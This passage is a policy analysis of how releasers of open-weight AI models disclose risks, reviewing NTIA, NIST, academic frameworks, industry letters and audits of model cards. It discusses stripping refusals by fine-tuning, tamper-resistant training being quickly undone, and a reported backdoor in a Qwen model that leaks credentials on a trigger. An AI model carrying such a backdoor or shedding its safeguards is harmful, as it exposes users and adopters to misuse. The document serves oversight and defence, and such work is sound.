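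That timing affects most of the grid, because restricting models is among the responses in 11 of the 16 boxes and the only response in two of them. A restriction can't undo the release of a model that people have already downloaded. In NTIA's defence, the restriction is for classes of models, so the government could test one open model after release and restrict the next. It could also rely on audits of closed models for early warning. But NTIA itself observed that an ability may be impossible to remove entirely from circulation once it appears in an open model.

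The template also has no entry for whether the testers left the safeguards in place, which could change the result. Suppose the materials come from an unrestricted specialist supplier. With the refusals on, testers find that only a person with a doctorate gets enough help to make the weapon, and the result falls in the grid's box for restricting the materials. With the refusals removed, a hobbyist with a bachelor's degree succeeds, and the result falls in the box for restricting models and weights as well. An evaluator who receives the releaser's results without knowing which version was tested could easily pick the wrong box.

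### NIST's draft guidance on misuse

In the same month, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), another Commerce Department agency, published voluntary guidelines for developers called *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), also known as AI 800-1. The US AI Safety Institute, which was then part of NIST, wrote the guidelines. They cover deliberate misuse, such as developing weapons, attacking computer systems and making sexual images of real people without their consent. Their seven objectives run from anticipating misuse before training to telling the public about it.

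NIST received comments from more than 70 experts and published a second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) in January 2025. Open models had been a point of contention. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), for instance, asked for guidelines suited to both open and closed models. The AI Alliance later claimed that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. NIST's announcement, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, described the new draft as more useful to developers of open models and clearer about marginal risk.

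The two drafts differ in several ways that matter for open releases.

| Subject | First draft, July 2024 | Second draft, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring dangerous abilities | Assess what an attacker could do with the weights and other tools | Get the best performance from the model, for example by fine-tuning it |
| Testing the safeguards | Record the results at varying levels of access | Record the level of access and summarise the results; consider also testing the model without safeguards |
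| If the risk is too high | Modify, delay or cancel the deployment | Modify or delay the deployment |
| Publishing weights | Consider when this is appropriate | Consider offering the model through the developer's servers first |
| Sharing detailed records | Choose independent recipients who can expose failings publicly | Share with other developers, deployers and others in the supply chain, as appropriate |

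The second draft is better on testing. A developer that followed it would fine-tune the model to find its full abilities and give testers access similar to an attacker's, up to the weights. The developer would also consider testing the model with and without safeguards. Together these steps make up most of a safeguard-removal test. The developer would then record the testers' expertise, resources, access and time, and how far they succeeded. If the testers had the weights and were asked to undo the refusals, that record would almost completely answer the question about safeguard removability.

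It is less clear that the public would see the record. In its objective on disclosure, NIST asks developers to publish regular transparency reports with the methods and results of their evaluations of "model capabilities, risks, and mitigations". Safeguards are mitigations, so a test of whether they can be removed appears to be covered. But NIST doesn't mention removability there, and developers can share the detailed records with selected companies without publishing them. Developers may also limit what they publish about their safeguards to avoid "rendering the safeguards ineffective". They could stretch that exception to cover the result of a removal test, as they could with the Partnership on AI's wording about protecting integrity.

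The second draft is weaker than the first in this respect. NIST originally wanted the records to go to people independent of the development process and free to disclose failings. In the second draft, the stated purpose of sharing them is to advance the science of AI safety. Other developers can learn from a removal test, but they have less reason than an independent auditor to complain publicly about a bad one.

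In the second draft, NIST also uses the term "residual risk" for the misuse risk that remains given the safeguards in place. It asks releasers to consider the level of access a release would give and to leave a "margin of safety" for new ways of getting around safeguards, but it does not tell them to assume that someone will remove those safeguards. For open weights, the margin of safety would have to be very large.

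NIST's advice specifically on open weights is short. In an appendix, NIST reminds developers that they will have very few ways to withdraw weights or prevent changes to them. It advises them to keep a channel for reports of misuse after release and to work with hosting sites against copies distributed to increase misuse. Unlike NTIA, NIST told developers what to do, and they could have started immediately.

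### After the executive order

NIST released the second draft on 15 January 2025. President Trump revoked the executive order five days later, which removed the main instruction behind both NTIA's report and NIST's guidelines.

NTIA had already finished its task, so it had nothing to withdraw. Its summary page, *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, was still on the agency's website in June 2026, with the advice to monitor risks and keep open the option of restricting weights. But the recommendations were never binding, and the president who had asked for them had left office.

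The fate of the NIST draft is less clear. NIST updated its announcement on 4 February 2025, after the revocation, and still invited comments until 15 March. The guidelines also rest partly on the National AI Initiative Act, which the president can't revoke by himself. But Digital Policy Alert's timeline of the process, *Updated guidelines on managing misuse risk for dual-use foundation models*, lists no final version after the consultation closed. In a March 2026 note in *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models*, Werner (2024) describes the guide as still an active initiative "as of August 14, 2025". This is the only sign that work continued, and it is weak evidence. Releasers can still follow the draft, but there is no final text to hold them to.

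The new administration set out its own policy in America's AI Action Plan in July 2025. The plan favours open-weight models, which it presents as useful to small businesses, researchers and American influence abroad. It leaves the decision to release weights to the developer and calls for the government to create a supportive environment, partly by improving access to computing power. Under the plan, NTIA's job is now to bring people together to help smaller businesses adopt open models. The plan's section on open models does not ask releasers to disclose residual risks or the results of removal tests.

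The plan still gives government a role in testing, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as the AI Safety Institute had been renamed in June 2025. CAISI's job under the plan is to evaluate advanced models for national security risks. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), CAISI tests general abilities such as software engineering, and works with other agencies to assess dangerous capabilities in cyber, chemical and biological domains. It has evaluated open models from China, including DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. NIST has also published AI 800-4, which collects practices and challenges in monitoring AI systems after deployment.

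Through this testing, the government collects its own evidence about open models, which is a small part of what NTIA recommended. For a model like DeepSeek's, whose developer is outside American jurisdiction, this may be the only evidence the government can count on getting. But CAISI can't test a foreign open model before its weights are public unless the developer cooperates, and it can't recover what the developer learned from its own tests before release. Adopters and officials still depend on the developer to choose to publish those findings.

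## Proposals from civil society, researchers and companies

Several of the civil society groups and companies that answered NTIA's 2024 consultation mainly wanted to prevent restrictions on open weights. They wrote less about what a releaser should publish, although some of their arguments have consequences for disclosure. In the same months, academic researchers set out how to assess the risk that an open release adds.

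### The 2024 letter and the comments to NTIA

Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, led an open letter urging the US Secretary of Commerce to protect openness in AI. The Partnership on AI (PAI) endorsed the letter and said the position in its own comment to NTIA was consistent with it. PAI argued that open models should face restrictions or "specific safety guidance" only where they pose greater or different risks than closed models.

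Applying this rule to guidance as well as restrictions has the same problem as NTIA's marginal-risk test, which is that much of the evidence of extra risk has to come from whoever releases the model.

PAI's rule would still support a request to report how easily an open model's safeguards can be removed. PAI named two features of open models that may add risk: nobody can reverse the release, and monitoring is hard afterwards. The ability to remove safeguards by changing the weights is a similar difference, because users of a hosted model never hold the weights. PAI didn't draw this conclusion about safeguards in its comment. It asked NTIA to encourage voluntary frameworks such as PAI's own 2023 guidance, which already included a circumvention test for open chat models.

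PAI also discussed measures against fake election media that work only if people behave responsibly. It considered them worthwhile because they slow the spread of harmful material, even though they can't stop a determined person. The same argument applies to refusal training in an open model. But if a safeguard is valuable because it causes delay, adopters and officials need to know how long the delay is, and a releaser could report this in hours and dollars.

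Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, told NTIA that safe development and open models are compatible, and asked for regulation flexible enough to change with the technology. When NTIA's report came out, the group's senior policy counsel, Nick Garcia, agreed that concrete evidence did not support many of the arguments for restrictions, and welcomed the plan to expand the government's capacity to monitor risks. His statement did not ask releasers to do anything, though the government could monitor open models much better if releasers published their tests.

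Microsoft (2024) came closer to asking for disclosure. It recommended voluntary frameworks for the responsible release of models and weights, to set expectations while longer-term international standards were being developed. It also wanted clear definitions of open-source AI and its components, so that policymakers could target the attributes that introduce risk. One of its examples was the ability to fine-tune a model, which also lets users remove refusal training.

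### What Kapoor and colleagues ask of developers

The most detailed work of this period is *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024), a position paper with 25 authors, led by researchers at Princeton and Stanford. It examines both the benefits and the risks of publishing weights. Several authors worked for organizations with a stake in the issue, including Meta, GitHub, Hugging Face and Mozilla AI, and two worked for the Center for Democracy and Technology. The authors state that the views are their own.

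Their one recommendation to AI developers is that releasers disclose which safety practices they have carried out and which they recommend or leave to others. They point out that people have fairly clear safety expectations of a hosted product, but nobody has settled how the releaser and users of an open model should divide responsibility. For example, a releaser might write, "We trained the model to refuse requests for malware. We do not supply a content filter, and anyone offering the model to the public should add one."

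An adopter could then check which protections exist, how well they work if anyone has measured that, and which ones to add.

The recommendation does not cover how easily users can remove the protections, although Kapoor and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that fine-tuning can remove a model's safety training. Someone releasing a model could follow the recommendation by listing refusal training among their practices, and an adopter planning to retrain the model would still not know whether the refusals were likely to survive.

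### The marginal-risk framework

The better-known part of the paper is a framework for analysing marginal risk, which Kapoor and colleagues based on threat modelling in computer security. It has six steps:

1. Identify the threat. The analyst names a specific misuse, such as scam emails aimed at particular people, and describes who would do it, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the existing risk. This is how much of the misuse already happens, or could happen, without open models.
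3. Describe the existing defences, both technical ones such as spam filters and legal ones such as criminal penalties.
4. Give evidence of the marginal risk, which is what open models add once the analyst has taken the existing risk and defences into account.
5. Assess how easily society could defend against the added risk, including with new defences that use open models themselves.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions behind the analysis.

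The second step prevents the analyst from blaming a model for risks that already exist. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of a language model that supplies accurate information about dangerous pathogens. The analyst should check whether the same information is on the internet, and whether a lack of information is what stops most people from carrying out an attack, before attributing the risk to the model.

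"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" applies its risk assessment framework to seven earlier studies, each on a different misuse, and finds the risk analysis incomplete in six. The paper notes that an incomplete study isn't necessarily flawed, but is insufficient on its own to show that open models increase the risk to society. An incomplete study also doesn't rule out an increase, which matters when the finding is quoted in favour of open release.

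The framework soon became a common reference. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, restates its six steps, and NTIA used the idea of marginal risk to decide which dangers to consider.

### An example: finding flaws in software

Kapoor and colleagues applied their framework to two risks. One is automated vulnerability detection, in which a program searches other software for flaws that an attacker could exploit. In February 2024, they judged the marginal risk of open models in this area to be low. A releaser in late 2026 could not repeat that judgement without a new analysis, because it depended on what models could do at the time. The table gives their analysis and, beside it, what a releaser would have to publish to complete each step for a new model. The last column is an inference from the framework, which they did not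 write as a disclosure standard.

| Step | Analysis by Kapoor and colleagues in 2024 | What a releaser would publish |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Individual hackers, small groups and states automate the search for flaws | The attackers it considered, their skills and budget, and whether they could retrain the model |
| Existing risk | Attackers need only one flaw and already have automated tools | How existing tools and downloadable models perform on the same test |
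| Existing defences | Defenders use similar tools, build several layers of protection and pay people who report flaws | Which of these defences would still work against an attacker who has the model |
| Marginal risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with an open model | Results with the safeguards removed, compared with existing tools, other open models and a hosted model |
| Ease of defence | Models can also help defenders find flaws and analyse malicious software | What defenders can do with the model, and whether they had access before the public |
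| Uncertainty | Assumes that defenders keep better access to the best tools | When it ran the tests, how hard the testers tried, and which results would change its conclusion |

The fourth step requires a safeguard-removal test, because an attacker would use a copy without refusals.

The releaser also has to choose what to compare the new model with. Suppose testers hide 100 flaws in a set of programs. A conventional tool finds 30, the best open model already available finds 45, and the new model finds 52 after the testers remove its refusals. Testers posing as attackers also try a hosted model, but its provider blocks their accounts after they have found 20. In this example, the new model finds 22 more flaws than the conventional tool, 7 more than the best existing open model and 32 more than the hosted model.

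All three differences are correct, but they measure different things. The 7 measures how much worse the situation becomes if the releaser publishes the weights today. The 32 measures what the releaser gives up by publishing the weights instead of running a similar service itself. A releaser that reports only the 7 is truthful but has picked the most flattering number. Kapoor and colleagues allow for several baselines and warn against assuming that a hosted model's safeguards work. For software flaws, they doubt that a company could reliably tell an attacker from a security professional, since both might send the same request.

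Their second example, where they found considerable marginal risk, is sexual images altered or generated to show a real person without consent. People made such images long before open image models existed, first with Photoshop and later with simple face-swapping tools, and one Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 of them. But open models let people fine-tune a version to depict a particular person. Once somebody shares that version, others can use it with little skill, and it may run on an ordinary laptop or phone. Users can also easily get around the safeguards on open image models, while developers of closed ones can enforce theirs.

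The framework therefore doesn't always favour open release. In this case, Kapoor and colleagues thought it was too late to stop the general models from spreading, and recommended acting against versions made for abuse and against distribution of the images.

They also list the framework's limits. It does not weigh a release's benefits against its risks, so it can't determine whether a model should be published. It covers only threats that someone has already thought of. It can show that releasers, hosting sites and social media companies need to cooperate, but it can't make them do so.

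Disclosure would also take a lot of work. A releaser that completed six steps for each of the seven misuses in the paper would have to write 42 analyses, some of them requiring expensive tests. That is reasonable for a company with a model near the frontier, but not for a university laboratory with a small one. In a lighter version, releasers would run a few tests with the safeguards removed and complete the six steps only where the new model clearly does better than what people can already download.

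### No special duties, or a higher bar

Opponents of special duties for open models can make a strong case that rules should depend on risk, because a harm is equally bad whether the model behind it was open or closed. Closed models also carry risks. Outsiders can trick hosted models into misbehaving, and they have to take the company's word for most of its safety claims, whereas anyone can check an open model. Kapoor and colleagues cite the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored major developers and indicated that those with open models tended to be more transparent than their closed competitors. Extra duties on open releases would therefore fall on the companies that already tended to disclose more.

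Some duties would also be impossible to meet. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a releaser can do little to monitor or control how others use its model, so a law that made it responsible for all later uses might in practice end open release. The public would then lose benefits, including in security. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* gives an example from a 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face needed AI to investigate, but closed tools could not distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked the work. It instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 actions and contain the intrusion.

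NVIDIA sells the chips that run open models and has agreed to buy Hugging Face, so it is not neutral. Its example is still a good argument for access to capable models that don't refuse legitimate security work. But it has little bearing on disclosure, because better documentation for GLM 5.2 would not have hindered Hugging Face.

Those who want a higher standard argue that developers need better evidence before releasing a model because nobody can recall the weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) make this argument in *Beyond the Binary*, written for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. They accept that open-weight models had not yet led to widespread catastrophic misuse, but argue that this doesn't show the models are safe. If nobody tests for a dangerous ability before release, people may discover it only when somebody uses it.

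Özcan and colleagues also object that each company decides for itself what is too dangerous to publish. In 2025, Anthropic flagged potentially high chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from its closed model Opus 4. The May 2025 update of DeepSeek's open-weight R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. The comparison illustrates how little one company's caution achieves when another can publish a model of similar ability. It doesn't prove that R1 was dangerous, because, as Özcan and colleagues concede, those benchmarks don't measure the risks that worried Anthropic.

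Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* argues that supporters of open models have their own reason to want clear thresholds for release, because one serious incident could turn the public against all open models.

Both sides accept that releases are irreversible and that safeguards can fail. They disagree mainly about what should happen while the evidence is incomplete. Opponents of special duties would let developers publish until somebody shows that open weights cause additional harm. Özcan and colleagues would let them publish only with credible evidence that they can control the risks. These rules lead to opposite decisions about a new model, because outsiders know almost nothing about it.

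Disclosure is a more modest demand than restriction, and most objections to special duties don't apply to it. A releaser can test its own model and publish the results without monitoring anyone or taking access away from adopters. The objection about cost remains, especially for small developers. Another objection is that disclosure is too weak, because a releaser could publish a terrible result and release the model anyway.

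### Releasing models in tiers

Özcan and colleagues propose that a model's openness should depend on how safe its developer can show it to be. Most models could remain open to everyone. A frontier model that exceeds a safety threshold but is valuable for science could go only to researchers whose identity and credentials the developer has verified. Özcan and colleagues compare this with dbGaP and UK Biobank, two biomedical collections that researchers must apply to use. Other people could run experiments on the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier.

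Unlike PAI's staged release, this approach might keep a model with verified researchers permanently.

Özcan and colleagues recommend that the developer present its evidence in a safety case, the format used by the UK's AI Security Institute. A safety case consists of precise claims, the evidence for them, and an argument connecting the two. For an open model, a claim might be that someone with a biology degree and $10,000 could not get useful help with a weapon, even after retraining the model. The evidence would include a safeguard-removal test. The argument would have to explain why the testers were a fair substitute for a real attacker, which a table of results in a model card usually does not do.

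The main thing missing is the thresholds. Özcan and colleagues want AI safety institutes to develop them with specialists in fields such as biology and chemical weapons, and they think formal international standards would take too long. Until someone sets the thresholds, a developer can't know which tier its model belongs in and would have to choose its own thresholds. The decision would then depend on the company again, which is the problem the tiers were supposed to solve.

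It is also uncertain how much the public would learn. Özcan and colleagues complain that without transparency and common standards, nobody can verify whether a company follows its own safety framework or whether the framework works. But their advice to developers concentrates on assessing risks and controlling access. For the most sensitive subjects, they suggest safety institutes could work with security agencies, use classified information, and pass on guidance without exposing vulnerabilities. That may be wise for biological weapons, but an adopter would have to trust the institute's conclusion without seeing the results.

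The tiers could become less restrictive if safeguards improved. Özcan and colleagues mention Deep-Lock, which might encrypt a model's parameters so that only people with a key could modify the model. They describe such protections as early-stage. Even a perfect version would prevent a hospital or university without the key from adapting the model.

### The companies' letter of July 2026

The argument about restrictions returned on 24 July 2026, when a group of companies published a letter calling on the United States to support open-weight models. *Major tech firms urge US to embrace open weight models* (Ergocun, 2026) counted 25 signatories that day, including Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI, which both offer mostly closed models, joined over the following weekend and that Anthropic did not sign. By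 3 August the total had passed 270, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) page, which lists the signatories with the full text. The list includes Mozilla, Hugging Face, GitHub and Mistral but not DeepSeek or Alibaba, whose absence is unsurprising because the letter is about American leadership.

The companies acknowledge that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because whoever releases them loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argue against prohibiting open weights because attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They also argue that dependence on a few closed models would leave society exposed if one failed or someone broke into it. The companies ask the government to improve access to computing power, pay for shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid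 premature restrictions. They want protections to respond to "real and demonstrated harms".

The signatories address all their requests to policymakers and don't promise to publish anything about their own models. They don't mention model cards, removal tests or residual risk. A short political letter may not be the place for a disclosure standard, and the omission doesn't mean the companies oppose one. But a one-sentence commitment by more than 270 organizations to report their safety tests would have had considerable influence.

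It would also have strengthened their main safety argument, which is that open models can be safer because a large community can examine them, find weaknesses and develop protections. That community works faster if it knows what the releaser has already tested, because researchers don't have to repeat those tests.

The companies support this claim by comparing open weights to open-source software, but the comparison is only partly convincing. Programmers can read the code that causes a flaw in open-source software and propose a repair, while researchers who find a flaw in an open-weight model usually can't see the training data and so may not know what caused it. The releaser's own account of training and testing is therefore more important than it would be for software.

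### What Microsoft and NVIDIA tell adopters

Three months after the letter, two of its first signatories, Microsoft and NVIDIA, published a joint paper with advice on managing these risks. Scovetta (2026) announced it on 16 October in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. The paper, the first of a planned series, is for organizations that run open-weight models themselves.

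According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, Microsoft and NVIDIA sort the risks into five categories (cybersecurity, data protection, content, interaction between people and AI, and bias) and 30 narrower types. They argue that openness alone doesn't determine how risky a system is. Open models differ in practice because adopters often receive only a set of files and have to supply the safeguards and monitoring themselves.

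The table lists what Microsoft and NVIDIA advise adopters to find out or provide, and what that advice suggests about the information adopters receive from releasers.

| What the adopter has to do | What the releaser has probably not supplied |
|---|---|
| Confirm that the file is the one the developer published | A cryptographic signature, in the case of some models |
| Allow for safeguards that fine-tuning, merging or compression has weakened | Test results showing how well the safeguards survive these changes |
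| Work out what could go wrong in its own use of the model | Risks and limitations in enough detail to apply to that use |
| Decide what evidence and controls it needs | A list of the protections it has left to the adopter |
| Watch for new variants, misuse techniques and vulnerabilities | A dependable way to hear about problems found after release |
| Add input filters, output checks, access limits and human oversight | Safeguards that work outside the model itself |

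These inferences vary in strength. Microsoft and NVIDIA tell adopters to record an open risk when a model has no signature, which would be unnecessary if every releaser signed its files. The third row is weaker evidence that releasers have failed, because no releaser can foresee every use, and a bank would have to examine its own use even with an excellent model card. Careful security teams would also repeat some checks no matter how much the releaser had told them.

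A signature is useful because testing a model's behaviour can miss deliberate tampering. Help Net Security reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented processor to hide a backdoor in a copy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The altered model leaked a project's credentials when it encountered a particular trigger. An adopter that didn't know the trigger could run thousands of ordinary tests without detecting the backdoor. Comparing the copy with a signed original would show that someone had changed it.

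Even a valid signature proves only where the file came from. If the original developer built in an unwanted behaviour, the signed file would contain it too. Researchers at F5 Labs, another security company, told adopters of Chinese open-weight models that developers usually do not disclose the training data and that nobody guarantees the integrity of the training process. They added that developers elsewhere, including Meta, Google and Mistral, also have security limitations.

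The second row of the table relates most closely to safeguard removability. Merging a model with another or compressing it to run on cheaper machines can accidentally weaken its refusals, just as retraining can. A releaser that has run a safeguard-removal test could warn adopters how fragile the refusals are.

Leaving all the testing to adopters is wasteful. If 500 companies each spend a week examining the same model for the same weaknesses, they spend almost ten years of working time on something the releaser could have done once. They would still have to test their own modifications, but they could start from the releaser's results. Kapoor and colleagues proposed something similar in 2024, when they asked releasers to disclose which safety practices they were leaving to others.

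Microsoft's next project was also mainly for adopters. In November, Microsoft (2026) announced an AI Transparency Initiative with more than 40 organizations to develop open standards for making AI systems accountable and independently verifiable. It focuses on letting a company reconstruct what a model or agent did between a request and an outcome. That would help a security team investigate an incident, but it would not replace the tests a releaser runs before publication.

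Releasers may have more use for Model Risk Bench, a set of testing tools that NVIDIA launched on 1 December 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*, the set combines shared definitions of risk with evaluations and further training to correct weaknesses, and is publicly available on GitHub. Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking company, has built Microsoft and NVIDIA's list of risks into an index that compares the safety of open and closed models. The index includes both harmful and legitimate requests, so a model can't do well by refusing everything.

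That improves on a plain refusal rate, but a releaser would still need to run the same evaluations on a copy without safeguards.

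## Reviews of what releasers published in 2025 and 2026

Microsoft and NVIDIA's advice to adopters is only indirect evidence of what releasers disclose. Several groups of researchers have gathered more direct evidence by reading what companies published and counting how many covered each subject. These counts include only published work, so they don't distinguish a company that ran a safeguard-removal test and kept the results private from one that never ran the test.

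### RAND's review of 37 model families

In May 2026, RAND, a US non-profit research institute, published the broadest of these reviews of open releases, *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026). Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues argue that developers' evaluation practices mostly suit closed models and fail to account for risks specific to open weights. They propose "proportional evaluation" approaches and compare them with what developers did for 37 model families (groups of related models, such as one model in several sizes) released between January 2025 and April 2026.

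Only one of the 37 families fulfilled all four of the criteria that RAND labels PE1 to PE4. Most (at least 19) fulfilled none, so at most 17 met some but not all. A developer that met none has probably either not treated open weights as a separate testing problem or not told the public that it did.

RAND published the criteria after all 37 families were out, so the count doesn't show that any developer broke a promise. The people who proposed the criteria also did the grading, and the paper belongs to a RAND series for perspectives on policy issues. But the basic demand was not new. The Partnership on AI (PAI) asked for a circumvention test in October 2023, and NIST's January 2025 draft suggested fine-tuning a model to find its full abilities.

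RAND's count also weights every family equally. If the one well-tested family in 37 were very popular, far more than 3% of adopters would be using a well-tested model.

### Ten widely downloaded models

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, selected models by popularity instead. They ranked organizations by their total downloads on Hugging Face as of 15 October 2025, kept the top ten that had released a foundation model that year, and took the most downloaded model from each. They then searched the technical reports and model cards for five kinds of safeguard or safety practice:

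- Curating the training data so that the model does not learn harmful abilities.
- Tamper-resistant training, which tries to make safeguards survive later changes to the weights.
- Safeguard-removal tests.
- Releasing the model in stages.
- Provenance methods, which help people identify copies of a model and trace what others have made from it.

The table gives their results for training data and removal tests. None of the ten developers mentioned any of the other three.

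| Model | Releaser | Curating training data for safety | Safeguard-removal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | One to three sentences | No mention |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | No mention | No mention |
| Gemma 3 | Google | One to three sentences | No mention |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | A paragraph | A separate paper |
| Nemotron-Nano | NVIDIA | A paragraph | No mention |
| Granite 3.3 | IBM | A dedicated section | No mention |
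| Phi-4 | Microsoft | A paragraph | No mention |
| EXAONE-Deep | LG AI Research | No mention | No mention |
| Llada-8B | GSAI-ML | No mention | No mention |
| GLM-4.5 | Z.ai | No mention | No mention |

Ten models and five practices make 50 possible entries, of which developers had filled seven. Six of the seven concern training data.

Casper and colleagues warn that this is not a scorecard and that "no mention" does not mean a developer did nothing. They recorded how much each developer wrote and did not judge the quality of the work. Filtering the original training data is the measure most likely to survive an attack, but some of the six described only safety training at a later stage, so fewer than six reported such filtering.

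An accurate statement that a developer filtered its training data gives an adopter little information about how easily the safeguard can be removed. According to Casper and colleagues, filtering out a whole field of science or engineering seems to build a durable safeguard, while filtering out toxic language does not. They add that model cards often omit how much data the developer removed, which makes filters hard to compare. A filtered model may also regain some of the missing knowledge by looking it up. In one experiment they cite, a model with no knowledge of biological threats still answered questions about them when researchers gave it a textbook or paper containing the answers. A useful disclosure would therefore name the subjects removed and report how the model performs with a search tool.

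The complete absence of tamper-resistant training is less surprising, because the technique doesn't yet work well. Casper and colleagues write that attackers have consistently undone the leading methods within dozens of steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights. In tests by other researchers, the best results were resistance to several hundred steps. A developer that tried such a method and saw it fail would have little to advertise, although adopters would benefit from knowing that it failed.

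This excuse doesn't apply to safeguard-removal tests, because a developer can run one on a model with weak safeguards and the result is informative either way.

The table also leaves out much of what developers publish about safety. Casper and colleagues excluded refusal training, content filters, usage policies and ordinary safety tests, either because these are not specific to open weights or because users can easily switch them off. Alibaba (Qwen3Guard), IBM (Granite Guardian) and NVIDIA (NemoGuard) released separate filter models. A company building a customer-service assistant might find a good filter more useful than anything in the table.

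Casper and colleagues also checked six image and video models that other researchers had identified as common tools for making deepfakes. Only two developers, Black Forest Labs with FLUX and Alibaba with Wan2.x, mentioned curating data for safety, in one to three sentences each. No developer mentioned any of the other four practices. This is worse than the result for language models because the harm is already happening. Casper and colleagues report that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual images of children. Stable Diffusion 1.x, one of the six, predates all the guidance, so its developer could not have followed it.

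The two reviews are not fully independent, because Stephen Casper co-wrote both and they cover some of the same period. One selected its ten models using download figures from October 2025, and RAND's covers model families only up to April 2026, so neither can show whether developers improved later in 2026.

### Estimating how many followed PAI's baseline

Nobody has scored these releases against the full text of PAI's guidance. They can't be scored against NTIA's recommendations, which are addressed to the government. The two reviews do allow a rough estimate for one part of PAI's baseline, but this estimate is an inference that neither group of reviewers made.

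For an open chat model, the baseline includes testing whether users can circumvent the safety features after release, and publishing the methods and results. A releaser that did both would presumably have met at least one of RAND's criteria, since they cover the evaluation of open weights and a circumvention test is one such evaluation. If so, at most 18 of the 37 families could have followed this part of the baseline, because at least 19 met none of the criteria. The true number is probably much smaller, because a family could meet a criterion without running such a test. In the table of ten models, one developer reported a removal test, and the same proportion of 37 families would be about four.

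The estimate could be too low if RAND's criteria are much stricter than PAI's, which a releaser could arguably meet with a single sentence. But Casper and colleagues would have recorded even one sentence about a removal test, and they found none for nine of the ten models. The estimate could also be too low because a releaser that tested only whether clever wording gets past a model's refusals might claim to have followed PAI, and Casper and colleagues' table would not count that test.

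It could also be too high. Most of the ten models come from large companies with safety staff, and less prominent releasers may well have done worse.

The estimate covers only the circumvention test, so many releasers with a blank in the table may have published everything else in PAI's baseline.

### Open and closed developers in the Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers developers of both open and closed models, so it can show whether open developers disclose less than others, which reviews of open models alone can't. Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton have compiled it since 2023 by scoring companies on 100 indicators, each for something a company could disclose. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the 13 companies in the December 2025 edition averaged 41 points, 17 below the average the year before.

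That fall happened partly because the researchers made several indicators harder, but companies also cooperated less. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report on themselves dropped from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

The five open-weight developers outscored the eight closed ones on average, both overall and in every domain of the index, consistent with the pattern in the 2023 edition. Their scores varied widely, though. IBM scored 95, the highest score any company has received, while DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26. Meta was also in the bottom half. IBM's score alone contributes 19 points to the five-company average, so the average is a poor guide to how the other four scored.

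Meta's decline also weakens the argument that special duties for open models would burden the companies that already disclosed the most. Among the six companies scored in every edition, Meta fell from first in 2023 to fifth in 2025. Its score dropped 29 points between 2024 and 2025.

Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) scores one flagship model per company. For OpenAI and Google, these are o3 and Gemini 2.5, which are both closed, so the scores don't cover the documentation for the two companies' open-weight models, gpt-oss and Gemma. The researchers had to compile the reports for Alibaba and DeepSeek themselves, and may have missed information those companies could have pointed out. Meta submitted its own report but still scored poorly.

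A total out of 100 also combines different subjects. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that ten of the companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, disclosed none of the key information about environmental impact. That information matters to the public, but an adopter can't use it to judge whether a model's refusals will survive retraining. A company could gain points by publishing its energy use while disclosing nothing about its safeguards.

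Closed developers did worse on average in the index, which makes it harder to blame openness itself for poor disclosure. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also found that developers of frontier models rarely report results on responsible-AI benchmarks. Open releases need one additional test, however, and most of their documentation doesn't include it.

### What companies publish after release

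A model card can only predict how people will use a model, but information collected after release could show whether the prediction was right. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviews how much of this information 13 organizations share, drawing on more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. *Report on foundation model impacts released* (Smith, 2026) lists all 13 organizations, which include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and Stability AI, but not the developers of the GLM and Kimi models.

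In their report, Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya rated progress on four practices: sharing information about how people use the models, supporting research on the models' effects on society, reporting incidents and policy violations, and sharing user feedback. They divided these into 19 smaller activities. The leading organizations made "significant" progress on usage information and "moderate" progress on the rest. The other organizations made moderate progress on research and feedback but "limited" progress on incident reporting. Their rating for usage information is uncertain because PAI's web page gives it as "limited" in one table and "moderate" in another.

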